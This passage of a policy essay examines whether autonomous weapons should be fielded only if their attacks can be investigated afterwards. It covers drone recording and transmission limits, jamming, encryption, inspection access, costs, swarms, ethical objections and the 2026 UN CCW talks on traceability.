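Each still image takes about 1.6 seconds to send. If the drone takes one every two seconds from the start of the dive, it sends the last one just before impact and has time to send the log entries between images. A better camera would not help, because the radio limits how fast the drone can send images. UNITED24 Media reports that an upgraded version of the Shahed, a long-range attack drone, has an encoder that produces full high-definition video at 60 frames per second.

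At 25 frames per second, the full video would contain 500 images, so investigators with ten stills would have 2% of them. Those stills would probably be enough for a person to see that the vehicle was a lorry, and the log would show that the software scored it 0.81 as a troop carrier. But if the passengers climbed out and waved between two stills, the investigators would have no image of it.

Investigators also could not reliably rerun the software on altered images, because they would not have the originals. If a compressed still scores 0.74 in the replay, they can't tell whether the compression lowered the score or they have the wrong software version.

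The drone could reduce this loss by sending an exact copy of the image the software scored. An uncompressed colour image of 128 by 128 pixels is about 49 kilobytes, no larger than one of the stills. This would work if the software classifies small cut-outs of the frame, but not if it needs the whole frame. The drone should also send a still when it selects the lorry, which may happen well before the dive.

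### When jamming cuts the link

Sending data back from a weapon during an attack requires a radio link, and armies want autonomy largely because links fail. DroneXL (2026) describes a Ukrainian system in which an operator marks a target from up to 1,000 metres away and the drone completes the strike autonomously, even if it loses all contact. RBC-Ukraine, citing *Le Monde*, reports that the last 400 to 500 metres of the flight are autonomous. At 90 kilometres per hour, the drone covers that distance in 16 to 20 seconds. The software may therefore be in control during the same seconds in which no data arrive.

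For this system, the launch station would still hold the most important evidence, because the operator chose the target while the link was working. The system is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. If the imaginary drone chose the lorry after losing contact, the station would have the search area, time limit, settings and software version, but no picture of the lorry. Investigators could show that the commander had sent the drone down a road full of refugees, but not whether the drone had mistaken something for a troop carrier or, if it had, what that was.

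*Drone Forensics*, from the NATO-accredited Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), notes that drone systems already create and store information in their ground stations, including phones used as controllers. Keeping these records at the station costs very little, and they survive unless the enemy hits the station or someone deletes them.

A second drone could fill part of the gap by filming the attack from a distance and returning with the video. Ukrainian units already collect more than one view of many strikes. They earn points for hits, which they can spend on new equipment, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that each claim needs at least two supporting videos. But an observer drone costs money, usually needs a crew and may be shot down. Its video would show the lorry and the explosion but not the software's scores. It may also be unable to follow an attack drone that searches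 for targets far behind the front.

Some drones can also send a short message over a mobile network. The V2U, a Russian loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence says can select targets with artificial intelligence, carries a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator, according to UNITED24 Media. Twenty seconds of log entries would fit in a 20-kilobyte message. But TechRadar quotes a description of a Russian drone that "had only a camera and a computer". Such a drone would be unable to send anything.

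A strict rule could require a drone to abandon an attack unless it has first sent a record of its target. An enemy could then stop every such drone just by jamming it. That is a serious drawback on a front line, where a force may depend on drones that keep working under jamming, but it is easier to accept on a road that civilians use.

### Sites and records in enemy hands

Investigators often can't reach the place where a weapon struck. The attacker holds the mission settings, while the other side has the wreckage and the witnesses. Zoria (2026) reports in *Russia's strikes on Ukraine killed 24 in a single day* that Russian attacks killed 24 people across Ukraine on 2 December 2026, with the most casualties in Kyiv. Kryzhanivska writes that drones with autonomous guidance were among the weapons that struck the city that day. Ukrainian investigators could collect the drones' wreckage within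 hours, but any record of the targets and limits Russian crews set would be in Russia.

An attacker can meet its part of the condition without visiting the site, because it holds the records needed to explain the software's choice and the commander's decision. But it needs access to the site, or at least to witnesses, to find out who died. An outside body that received material from both sides could analyse the incident better than either side could.

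A record on board creates a risk if the enemy captures it. In 2023, Ukrainian forces shot down a Russian drone, found a launch site's coordinates on its memory card, and struck the site with artillery, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *National Guard shoots down Russian drone and strikes invaders' positions* (2023). A drone crew that had heard of this case would have good reason to remove the card.

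Encryption deals with most of this risk. The drone would carry a public key, which can encrypt data but not decrypt it, and the matching private key would stay at headquarters. Whoever captured the drone could not read the stored log. The drone could also wait until it reached the search area to start recording its position, since the station already has a record of where the flight began.

These measures have weaknesses. A drone that falls intact with its power on may still hold recent data unencrypted. If the force loses the private key, nobody can read the record, and a force with something to hide might lose it on purpose, so an outside body would need a second key. Encrypting the log also can't fully protect the recognition software, which the drone has to be able to run. But the enemy can capture that software whether or not the drone has a recorder, so the recorder adds less danger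 than it first appears to.

### Who may read the records

A force could let outsiders examine its records without making them public. Inspectors with security clearance would read everything and publish their conclusions, but not the underlying data. They might do the reading on the force's premises, because states resist sharing source code.

In *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) recommend a database that would help these inspectors. Developers would keep one for each weapon, listing its autonomous capabilities, the known risks of each, and the people responsible for them from design to use. The proposal is modelled on aviation, where investigators look for the cause of an accident across the aircraft's whole life. Conn, Assaad and Tessier expect most such databases to stay confidential or secret.

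Ukraine has shown that a country at war can share sensitive material. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) reports that Ukraine has opened a platform for training military AI, with about five million labelled battlefield images, to Denmark's defence AI centre and 12 British companies. But these partners are helping Ukraine fight. Inspectors looking for violations would offer a military much less in return, so it would probably admit them only if legally required to.

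Clearance is a further problem because the state that fired the weapon would normally decide who gets it. The families of the people in the lorry would have to trust inspectors whom that state had approved and who could not show them the evidence. A panel from several countries, including some members the attacking state had not chosen, would be easier to trust, but it would be harder to get that state to accept it.

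### What a recorder adds to a cheap drone

An autonomous system can cost less than a mobile phone. Ukrainska Pravda's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025) gives a price of 18,500 hryvnias, roughly $450, for a drone that follows a target on its own after detecting it. A version with thermal imaging and autonomous targeting costs 48,000 hryvnias, or a little over $1,000, according to razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone*. Part of the appeal is that such drones can destroy far more expensive targets. Chiu (2026) describes a case in *Ukraine Kills Russia's $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* in which the target cost more than 47,000 times as much as the weapon.

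A crash-proof flight recorder would make no sense on a $450 drone, but a drone that recognises targets already carries a camera and a computer. iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* reports that the V2U has a $249 computer module and a solid-state drive. Two hours of video at 5 megabits per second take up 4.5 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory card.

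Suppose that storage, encryption and a slightly better radio add $20 to each drone. In July 2026 two companies began delivering 50,000 drones with autonomous terminal guidance to Ukraine, according to Janes (2026). On an order of that size, the extra parts would cost $1 million, enough to buy about 2,200 of the $450 drones instead. A force would give up roughly 4% of its drones. That loss matters to an army that is short of them, but it doesn't make the condition impossible to meet. Observer drones and the people to fly them would cost far more.

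### More attacks than investigators

Averre reports that Ukraine's defence ministry recorded about 105,800 drone hits in January 2026 and 257,264 in October, or about 8,300 a day in October. If one analyst needed an hour to check each hit, checking October's hits would require about 1,600 full-time analysts. A full inquiry, with interviews and tests of the software, can take months.

Ukraine checks its strikes. Troops upload their videos to DELTA, the forces' battlefield management system, and specialists at Brave1, a government defence-technology programme, verify the results. "We clearly record every single hit," President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said (Military Times, 2026). About 95% of drone units had joined the points scheme by the spring, according to *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered* (2026). Few armies have been under more pressure, which suggests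 that records can be collected even in a major war.

However, Ukraine collects these records to learn which weapons work, not to find violations. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister behind the scheme, told the BBC in *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* that it was mainly about good data and using limited resources well. Units earn points for video of a burning tank but have no similar reason to upload video of a burning family car. An archive filled for rewards will probably be least complete for the attacks investigators most need to see. To meet the condition, drones or stations would have to store a record of every attack automatically, including misses and aborted attacks.

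Investigators could then reserve full inquiries for a few cases. These should include every credible report of civilian harm and every attack in which the log shows that the weapon left its search area or did not follow an order. Software could sort the rest. Ukraine's Avengers system, which detects military equipment in video, already analyses more than 100,000 streams a month. But software trained on the same images as the drone may also mistake the lorry for a troop carrier.

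People checking a random sample of attacks would catch some of the cases that the software misses. If 1% of attacks involved a hidden error, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% did, the same sample would have a 26% chance, although October's total would contain about 257 such attacks. Investigators would then need a sample of about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Sampling can therefore find common faults with relatively little work, but it can't replace reports from survivors.

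### Swarms

In a swarm, several drones share information and may reach a decision together. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) says the V2U may be able to operate this way.

Suppose five drones look at the lorry and attack if their average score for "troop carrier" is at least 0.80. They score it 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.60, which averages 0.81. If the first drone's record is missing, the other four average 0.775, and investigators can't explain why the swarm attacked. The drone that hit the lorry may not be the one whose score raised the average above 0.80.

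Each drone should log the messages it receives as well as those it sends, so that any survivor holds the scores of the drones that were destroyed, though probably not their images. In this respect, a swarm may leave better evidence than a single drone, because the surviving drones can bring the record back. The benefit disappears if the whole swarm attacks at once or if jamming splits it into groups with different information.

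Even when the machines in a swarm share a decision, a person has still chosen the threshold, the averaging rule and the road, and the station can record those choices once for the whole swarm.

### Opponents who ignore the rule

In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, retired US Air Force general David Deptula argues against restricting autonomous weapons by treaty. He writes that major combatants often ignore such agreements, that Russia and China are not inclined to follow international humanitarian law, and that a country defeats itself by showing restraint when its rivals do not.

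This argument is much stronger against a ban than against a duty to keep records. A force that stores its mission settings loses no firepower, and it learns why its weapons fail. Ukraine keeps strike videos while fighting Russia, which Deptula cites as a habitual violator. Russia seems to want such data too. Kryzhanivska relays an analyst's view that Russia uses its strikes on Ukrainian cities to calibrate AI guidance and assesses the damage from civilians' footage. Both sides therefore have a military reason to keep records, but not to share them.

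Deptula also wants developers to build accountability into the algorithms, and counts "traceable", one of the US military's principles for AI, among promising first steps. So he objects mainly to binding treaties, but his objection does apply to the more demanding versions of the condition. If one side's drones must turn back when jammed and the other side's carry on, the first side will lose battles that it might have won. A state must follow IHL even when its enemy breaks it, but states would be reluctant to accept a new duty that could lose them battles.

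### Three weapons compared

Simmons-Edler and colleagues list AI-enabled systems that range from disposable drones to naval vessels, and the practical objections apply to them very unevenly.

| | Ship's defence gun | Reusable armed drone | Disposable attack drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival of the recorder | Very likely, because it stays on the ship | Likely, unless the enemy shoots the drone down | Unlikely after a hit |
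| Sending data | Rarely necessary | Useful as a backup | Essential, and often impossible under jamming |
| Cost of recording | Trivial compared with the ship | Small | Small for storage, high for an observer drone |
| Risk of capture | Low | Moderate, with valuable software on board | High |
| Ability to meet the condition | Almost complete | High for drones that return | Complete mission records, but patchy evidence of the attack |

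The tapes from the *Vincennes* showed decades ago that a warship can keep a detailed record of what its sensors detected. A recorder on a ship's defence gun could use the ship's power, clocks and storage, and investigators could interview the crew.

The reusable drone might resemble the uncrewed aircraft that the US Air Force is building to fly alongside its fighters. It could return with complete video. It should also send stills and log entries throughout the mission, so that if the drone crashes or is shot down, investigators lose only the extra detail in the video.

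Investigators would get stills, scores and settings from the disposable drone if its radio link worked, and these should be enough to answer many questions about fault. Without the link, they might have only what people had decided before launch.

### Whether to exempt cheap weapons

Exempting cheap weapons would be simple, but it could leave most attacks outside the rule. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counted 819,737 video-confirmed drone strikes in 2025 and says that drones now destroy more than 80% of enemy targets. Most of these drones had human operators, and not all were cheap, but autonomy is spreading through the same class of weapon. The total includes 62,000 hits on light vehicles, which software could easily confuse with civilian traffic.

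A price limit would also give armed forces the wrong incentive. A force that wanted to avoid investigations could replace a reusable drone, which leaves good evidence, with several disposable ones that leave little.

A better rule would require forces to answer the same questions about every weapon but let the means of answering them vary. Whatever the weapon costs, every force can keep records at the launch station of the mission settings, the software version and who approved the attack. Further requirements could depend on where the force uses the weapon. On a road that civilians might use, a disposable drone would have to either send back a picture of its target or attack in view of an observer. Over an abandoned strip between two trench lines, station records might be enough, but the commander would have to record the evidence that the area was empty. Otherwise, commanders could avoid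 the stricter requirement by claiming that any area was empty.

A requirement based only on location would still not protect soldiers who are trying to surrender. They are most likely to do so where there are no civilians, and a drone that kills them there without a link or an observer would leave no evidence that they were surrendering. Nearly 240,000 of the strikes Ukraine counted in 2025 were against personnel. Weapons that target people should therefore have to meet the stricter requirement everywhere, even though jamming would then prevent some of them from being used.

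## Does accountability afterwards justify fielding a weapon?

Accountability afterwards does not by itself justify fielding a weapon, and hardly anyone has argued that it does. Supporters of requiring post-incident analysis mostly make the weaker claim that a force should not field a weapon if nobody could investigate its attacks. Critics point out that an inquiry cannot bring back the dead, which shows that the requirement is not enough but not that a force can do without it.

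### Necessary or sufficient?

If the condition is necessary, a force may not field a drone that fails it, but a drone that meets it may still be unacceptable for other reasons. If the condition is sufficient, the force may field any drone that meets it.

Boulanin and Bo claim only that accountability afterwards is necessary. The Asser Institute's *New blog three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems* (2023), a summary from the legal research centre where Bo works, describes accountability as a way to explore what the law does or should demand, permit and prohibit. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) also argues that forces should deploy a system only when they can demonstrate clear lines of human accountability. Filler warns against confusing accountability with traceability, because a log is only a forensic record, while accountability requires a person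 to answer for what happened.

The Brazilian researcher Paulo Santos came closest to claiming that accountability is sufficient, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists debate *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition*. He argued that whoever orders the use of an autonomous weapon should answer for what it does, and that writing this into international law "might provide a sufficient basis" for regulation. But he also wanted strict rules on targets and opposed fielding weapons that could not comply with international humanitarian law.

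Sparrow treated responsibility as one requirement of fighting justly, so a force still has to meet the others even if somebody always answers for the deaths its weapons cause. His objection that nobody answers for deaths caused by autonomous weapons therefore does not imply that accountability is enough to make them acceptable.

### A challenge to necessity

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that someone must be to blame for every death in war. They compare weapons to bridges, which engineers build to a required level of reliability. If a 7-ton truck brings down a bridge marked for 5 tons, the driver is responsible. If the bridge falls because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if it falls in a flood expected once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because making it stronger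 would have wasted money needed elsewhere. They argue that the crucial question about an autonomous weapon is whether it distributes risk fairly, and that public authorities should regulate how reliable it has to be.

A single case is not enough to judge some products. Simpson and Müller imagine a malaria drug that is allowed to cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. One hallucinating patient doesn't show whether the drug exceeds that limit. Similarly, a regulator deciding whether to keep a drone in service might learn more from how many lorries it has hit in thousands of attacks than from reconstructing one attack.

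This is a good objection to making every decision about a weapon depend on finding a culprit. But a force can only count the wrong strikes that someone has recognised. If it makes 5,000 attacks and nobody examines the burnt-out vehicles, it will count no wrongly struck lorries. Simpson and Müller's standard therefore also depends on some investigation after fielding, although examining a random sample of attacks might be enough.

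The condition is hardest to defend when a weapon leaves no evidence but seems safer. Suppose tests suggest that a drone without a recorder would kill 20 civilians in a campaign, while a rival with one would kill 40. If these figures were certain, insisting on the drone with the recorder would lead to 20 more civilian deaths. But the figures come from a test range, and the force could not easily check them in the field. The force might justify an exception if independent observers watched enough of the attacks to confirm the lower figure.

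### What an inquiry cannot put right

If a drone's log proves that its commander sent it down a road full of refugees, the log may help convict her, but a conviction would not make the attack lawful or bring back the families it killed.

A weapon can also be fully traceable and still be indiscriminate. For example, a drone could be programmed to attack any vehicle longer than six metres, including buses. If it transmitted every image and score to two archives, and a named commander signed for each flight, investigators could fully explain every attack.

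The lawyer Thompson Chengeta made a related criticism of the Canberra Working Group's *Guiding Principles for the Development and Use of LAWS* (2020), which scholars and practitioners drew up after meeting in Australia in 2019. These principles for lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) hold people responsible for a weapon's intended effects and for any unintended effects they could have foreseen. They also call for higher authorisation when the risk to civilians is greater, and for limits on how long a weapon operates by itself. The group expressly took no position on whether such weapons are acceptable, following the Montreux Document, which sets out rules for private military companies without deciding whether states should hire them.

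Chengeta (2020), in *A Critique of the Canberra Guiding Principles on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, replied that this approach does not work for weapons. Military contractors can obey IHL, so lawyers can regulate their conduct and leave the other question open. But if a weapon is inherently unlawful, no guidance on its use can make it lawful. The principles require designers to build weapons that carry out the commander's intent, and Chengeta asked what should happen to weapons that don't. The group did not claim that its principles were sufficient, and several of them apply before an attack. Still, Chengeta was right that they don't identify any weapon that a state must reject.

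Chengeta also disputed the group's statement that it is a mistake to speak of delegating responsibility to machines. Chengeta argued that people can delegate a judgement to something incapable of making it, and that the law should forbid weapons designed for that purpose. Chengeta holds that a person must have a certain level of control over a weapon to be legally responsible for what it does. If so, a force can't give up control and offer accountability in exchange, because an inquiry might identify the commander but find that she had too little control to be responsible for the strike. She could still be at fault for activating a weapon she couldn't control, but her lack of control is also a reason not to issue it to her.

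### The dignity objection

Some critics would object even if the weapon never made a mistake and someone always answered for it. The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that people must not let an automated system decide to take a human life, a view Kahn (2022) calls "Prohibitionism". Asaro holds that a person must consider the particular life at stake before ending it. If a machine is better at telling soldiers from civilians, he thinks it should advise a person and let that person decide. Human Rights Watch writes that the weapons' algorithms "reduce people to data points". Heyns called using unmanned systems to deliver force in policing an "affront to human dignity", according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018).

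Post-incident analysis does not answer this objection. Suppose investigators establish that a drone gave a man a score of 0.93 as an enemy fighter and killed him, and that he was one. Asaro would still consider the killing wrong, and the accurate log would only be a record of that wrong.

One reply is that if machines kill fewer civilians and act less cruelly, saving lives may matter more than the indignity. Filler attributes this view to people who judge actions mainly by their outcomes. Another reply is that older weapons have the same fault, since a gunner who shells a trench doesn't consider the individual soldiers in it either. Sharkey (2018) notes that other weapons also compromise dignity and that the concept is ambiguous, and advises opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone.

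The objection is much stronger for a drone that hunts people than for a ship's gun that fires at missiles. A drone that hunts troop carriers is a harder case, because it looks for vehicles but kills the soldiers inside.

### Could a promised inquiry make attacks more likely?

Filler fears that military AI could be a "moral car wash", in which confidence scores and formal checks let leaders feel that a killing was technically authorised and not their own decision. *Crimes of dispassion* argues that official authorisation and routine weaken moral restraint in the people who use autonomous weapons, and that the technology strengthens both effects.

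Making post-incident analysis a condition for fielding could add to the problem, because a commander who knows that the drone records everything may feel that the system has already dealt with the moral question. If investigators have only ever checked whether officers completed a form on civilian traffic, she will complete the form. If they asked what she knew about the road, she would have a reason to find out. Filler thinks an audit trail can strengthen accountability by supplying the evidence against a commander, so shallow inquiries seem more dangerous than the records.

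### How much would the prospect of blame deter?

Some critics complain that inquiries come too late. The best-known reply is that people behave differently if they expect an inquiry. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much this effect depends on things other than the weapon's records.

Suppose a careless commander's drone harms civilians. The chance that someone notices and reports the harm is 0.5. If they do, the chance of an investigation is 0.2, and the chance that investigators can then attribute the harm to her is 0.3. If attribution always leads to consequences, her chance of facing them is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 3%.

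| | Noticed | Investigated | Attributed | Chance of consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3% |
| Much better records | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 9% |
| Perfect records | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 10% |
| Three times as many investigations | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 9% |
| Better records and more investigations | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 27% |

Better records triple the commander's risk of facing consequences, but that risk is still only 9%. Perfect records would raise it to 10%, because nine in ten cases never reach investigators. Tripling the number of investigations would deter her as much as better records would, and a force that did both would deter her far more.

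The 9% figure is generous because attribution does not always lead to consequences, as the Kabul strike showed. If only one attributed case in three led to a penalty, the figure would fall back to 3%.

On the other hand, records can make harm easier to notice. If the log automatically alerted an outside body whenever a drone left its search area, more cases would reach investigators. A commander who is repeatedly careless is also more likely to face consequences than one who lapses once. If the chance is 3% per incident and the cases are independent, a commander whose drones harm civilians on ten occasions has a 26% chance of facing consequences at least once. At 9% per incident, the chance is 61%, but it reaches that level only after her drones have harmed civilians ten times.

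The Future of Life Institute's *Who's to blame part 6* suggests a way to deter commanders even when records are poor. If an autonomous weapon commits an illegal act, the law would presume that the commander responsible for monitoring it was negligent unless she could show otherwise. She would want good records because she might need them to clear herself. A presumption of guilt fits badly with criminal trials, where prosecutors must normally prove their case, but a military could use one in deciding whether to remove her from command.

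Deterrence does not work on errors that nobody foresaw, but an inquiry can still prevent them from happening again. Suppose a fault in the drone's software causes one wrongful strike a month and would otherwise go unnoticed for a year. If investigators find it after two months and the force withdraws the drone, they prevent ten of the twelve strikes. This is probably the strongest reply to the complaint about timing, because it doesn't depend on anyone being guilty. The inquiry does have to be fast, as the second Patriot shootdown of 2003 showed.

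Supporters can also point out that armies judge human soldiers after the event. Filler adds that fear, time pressure and imperfect memory make soldiers' decisions opaque too, and that a machine may leave a better record. But a responsible army also trains recruits before sending them into battle, even though it can court-martial them afterwards. Simpson and Müller note that it is negligent to let a learner drive alone, and that a driving test establishes when they are competent to do so. The comparison with soldiers therefore supports testing a weapon before fielding it as well as investigating it afterwards.

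### What other rules would prevent

Critics of the condition have proposed other rules for autonomous weapons, mainly required human control, certification before use, a ban on attacking people and a full ban. States have not written any of them into a treaty on these weapons, and the Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that governments failed in November to authorise treaty negotiations.

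**Human control.** The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) calls for limits on the targets, area, duration, situations and scale of an autonomous weapon's use. If the drone had been limited to searching a fenced military depot for ten minutes, it would not have encountered the lorry. Such limits also help investigators, because a ten-minute flight produces a twelfth as much data to review as a two-hour one.

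Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued in Technology and Society that "meaningful human control" is too vague. It could mean launching the weapon from 4,000 miles away, or watching it until impact with the ability to abort. Even an attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and react, and stress and time pressure cause mistakes. The pilots who shot down the Black Hawks had full control of their missiles. These weaknesses are a serious objection to relying on an abort button, but not to limits on where and how long a weapon can operate, which don't depend on quick reactions.

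Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) warns that focusing talks on legal compliance could play down the broader importance of human control. If human control matters even when an attack is lawful, investigating violations afterwards cannot replace it.

Cummings would instead require people to certify before an attack that the target is legitimate and that the weapon can identify and hit it better than a person could in similar circumstances. In 2019 Cummings thought that a Tomahawk missile met this standard against fixed, well-mapped targets, but that weapons relying on machine learning to find moving targets did not. Engineers did not know how to test such systems for all the errors they might make. Cummings also wanted to end American manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

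A drone that chooses the wrong target less often than people do would not necessarily cause fewer deaths. Suppose people choose the wrong target in 4% of attacks and a certified drone does so in 2%. In 1,000 attacks, the drone would make 20 errors and people would make 40. But if the drone is so cheap and easy to use that the force makes 3,000 attacks, it would make 60. Certification also doesn't establish who is responsible for the remaining errors. Investigations could establish this and show whether the 2% rate holds in combat.

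The Minab strike shows another limit of certification, because certifying the missile does not correct a wrong choice of building. Cummings wrote that the line of accountability for choosing a target is clear, but the Pentagon's long silence about Minab suggests that outsiders can have trouble tracing it.

The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots want to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. This ban would answer much of the dignity objection and protect surrendering soldiers from drones that hunt people. It would not have saved the families in the lorry, because that drone targeted vehicles. States that adopted the ban would still need to make post-incident analysis a condition for fielding the weapons they kept.

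If every state obeyed a full ban on autonomous weapons, nobody would die in an attack by one. But Filler argues that a commander who refuses a more precise weapon may also be accepting avoidable civilian deaths. The ICRC doubts the promise of precision because recent high-technology wars have caused widespread devastation, but it does not want to ban all autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2026), which had earlier called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, urged governments in September to adopt a draft that combined prohibitions with regulations.

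A full ban would leave no autonomous weapons to field, so the condition would lose its original purpose, though its records might still be useful. Santos pointed out that a weapon's controls can look the same whether a person or a computer chooses the target, which makes a ban hard to verify. Gubrud and Altmann designed their sealed records to solve this problem. As the Future of Life Institute notes, a ban on "fully" autonomous weapons would not cover those with more limited autonomy, so attacks by those weapons would still need investigating.

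Chengeta calls the distinction between a ban and other binding rules artificial, because even supporters of a ban do not want to outlaw all autonomy. But the proposals would have different effects on particular attacks.

| Rule | Drone mistakes a lorry for a troop carrier | Drone hunting people kills a surrendering soldier | Tomahawk hits a school on an outdated target list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Prevented if the limits keep the drone off civilian roads | Prevented if someone sees the surrender in time | Not prevented, because people chose the target |
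| Certification | Less likely in the conditions tested | Less likely if the tests include surrender | Prevented only if someone checks the target again |
| Ban on attacking people | Not prevented | Prevented | Not prevented |
| Full ban | Prevented | Prevented | Not prevented, because a Tomahawk is not an autonomous weapon |
| The condition alone | Only later errors prevented | Only later errors prevented | Not covered |

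A state could combine the condition with every rule in the table except the full ban. It could prohibit weapons that target people, certify the others for particular conditions, limit where and for how long commanders may use them, and refuse to field any whose attacks it could not investigate. The other rules would make the investigations more useful, because without them investigators would first have to argue about what the commander should have done.

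## Have governments adopted the condition?

Governments have adopted only parts of the condition. In September 2026, the states discussing autonomous weapons at the UN agreed on a text about how people should control and answer for them, but only after deleting a traceability requirement. American and NATO policies call for military AI to be traceable, but neither makes fielding depend on whether investigators could reconstruct an attack.

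The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a few governments can remove a sentence that most others want.

### From human responsibility to investigating incidents

In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. They agreed that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons throughout a weapon's life, because accountability cannot be transferred to machines, and that these weapons should operate within a responsible chain of human command. The principles are not legally binding and do not mention investigations or records, so a force could follow them while using a drone that kept no log, as long as a responsible commander launched it.

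In 2021 the chair of the UN's expert group, the GGE, proposed language on investigating suspected violations, but the group could not agree on any substantive conclusions that year. *Principles and Good Practices*, a 2022 paper from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea, separated what the law already requires from what states would be wise to do, and treated investigating and reporting incidents as good practice. The United States relied on the same distinction in 2026.

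The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, was firmer. It said that states "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" to investigate, report and act on incidents that may involve violations of IHL. This covers more than suspected war crimes, so the state would have to investigate if the imaginary drone destroyed the lorry because nobody had tested the drone properly. But because the mechanisms are internal, the force that launched the drone would run the inquiry, and the draft did not require that force to keep any records.

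Under one clause, states were to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its own mission parameters without a person's intervention, including by learning during use. This would have helped investigators indirectly, by giving them more confidence that the weapon had carried out the mission its commander set.

*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some participants in an online consultation in January 2026 complained that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability had disappeared. None of the three words appears in the December draft, but the earlier language was only provisional, because the group treated every formulation that way until it had settled all of them. The loss of traceability mattered more than the loss of predictability, because the draft had no substitute for traceability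 but still prohibited the use of weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as IHL requires, which covers much of what people mean by predictability.

### How traceability returned and disappeared again

Stop Killer Robots asked for the missing concepts to be restored, and by the summer the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had put them back. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praises a paragraph in the July draft that required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The ICRC linked this paragraph to the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects and argued that together they put the IHL rules against indiscriminate attacks into practice. It therefore defended traceability mainly as a way to prevent unlawful attacks, with little emphasis on investigating them. The July draft placed traceability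 among the measures for a weapon's life cycle, separately from the prohibitions, so it would not have banned a weapon simply for being untraceable.

Pakistan's argument comes closest to the condition. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the 2 September debate, Pakistan's delegate pointed out that other paragraphs required individual accountability and effective investigation. He said neither would be possible after an attack unless designers had built in traceability and explainability. Bo and colleagues reason similarly, although Pakistan did not ask on this occasion for a ban on weapons that lack these features.

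At the same meeting, Türkiye's delegate said that when no person has chosen the target, the law has not settled which individual is criminally responsible, or "on what factual basis". Türkiye therefore wanted softer wording on accountability. The chair replied that this problem was exactly why the draft included terms such as traceability. That reply answered the factual part of Türkiye's doubt well, but better records would not settle the legal part, such as whether a reckless commander is guilty of a war crime.

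Russia objected that it still did not know what the terms meant or how states would apply them. It offered to work on definitions but would not accept the words without them. The objection had substance, though it may also have been convenient, because even supporters of the terms understood them differently. In the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session, Britain's delegate said that "traceable" generally refers to being able to reconstruct an AI system's life cycle, its data and the logic behind its outputs, not to tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker. Since that is close to explainability, Britain suggested mentioning only explainability. The next day, according to another United Nations transcript, a delegate from Nottingham University defined traceability as recording, retaining and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour.

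On either definition, the drone might count as traceable if its records showed why the lorry scored 0.81 as a troop carrier, even if nobody had noted who extended the search area. Supporters of the condition want to know both. Putting the word back into a future treaty could therefore, on its own, fail to require records of what people decided.

Utrecht University's delegate, speaking also for the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, proposed an addition to the paragraph on investigations that would avoid the argument over definitions. It said that states "should retain records such as operational logs" sufficient to review how a weapon had functioned. This wording is more useful than an undefined label, because a defence ministry can check whether a log exists. But "should" would make it a recommendation, and an operational log might not include the test report on lorries or show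 who had read it.

Russia and the United States also objected to the paragraph on investigations. Russia wanted to delete it, calling it interference in states' internal affairs. The United States wanted to replace "must" with "should", arguing that the draft had turned a "good implementation practice" into an obligation. Pakistan answered that the paragraph let each state design its own procedures. Ukraine said that the duty to have effective means of investigation reflects customary law and is not purely an internal matter. Ukraine and Pakistan had the stronger case on war crimes, which customary law already requires states to investigate. The American objection is stronger for lesser violations.

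On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft that kept "traceable" but dropped "explainable". Chile and Stop Killer Robots regretted the deletion. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said the paragraph on investigations now contained only "the essence that is needed" and did not dictate to states.

The group was due to finish on 4 September. That afternoon the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for continuing past a deadline, and moved the talks to a closed room. The group's report is dated 4 September, although the meeting ended in the early hours of the next day. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version no longer refers to traceability, or to predictability, reliability or explainability, and blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for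 weakening the text.

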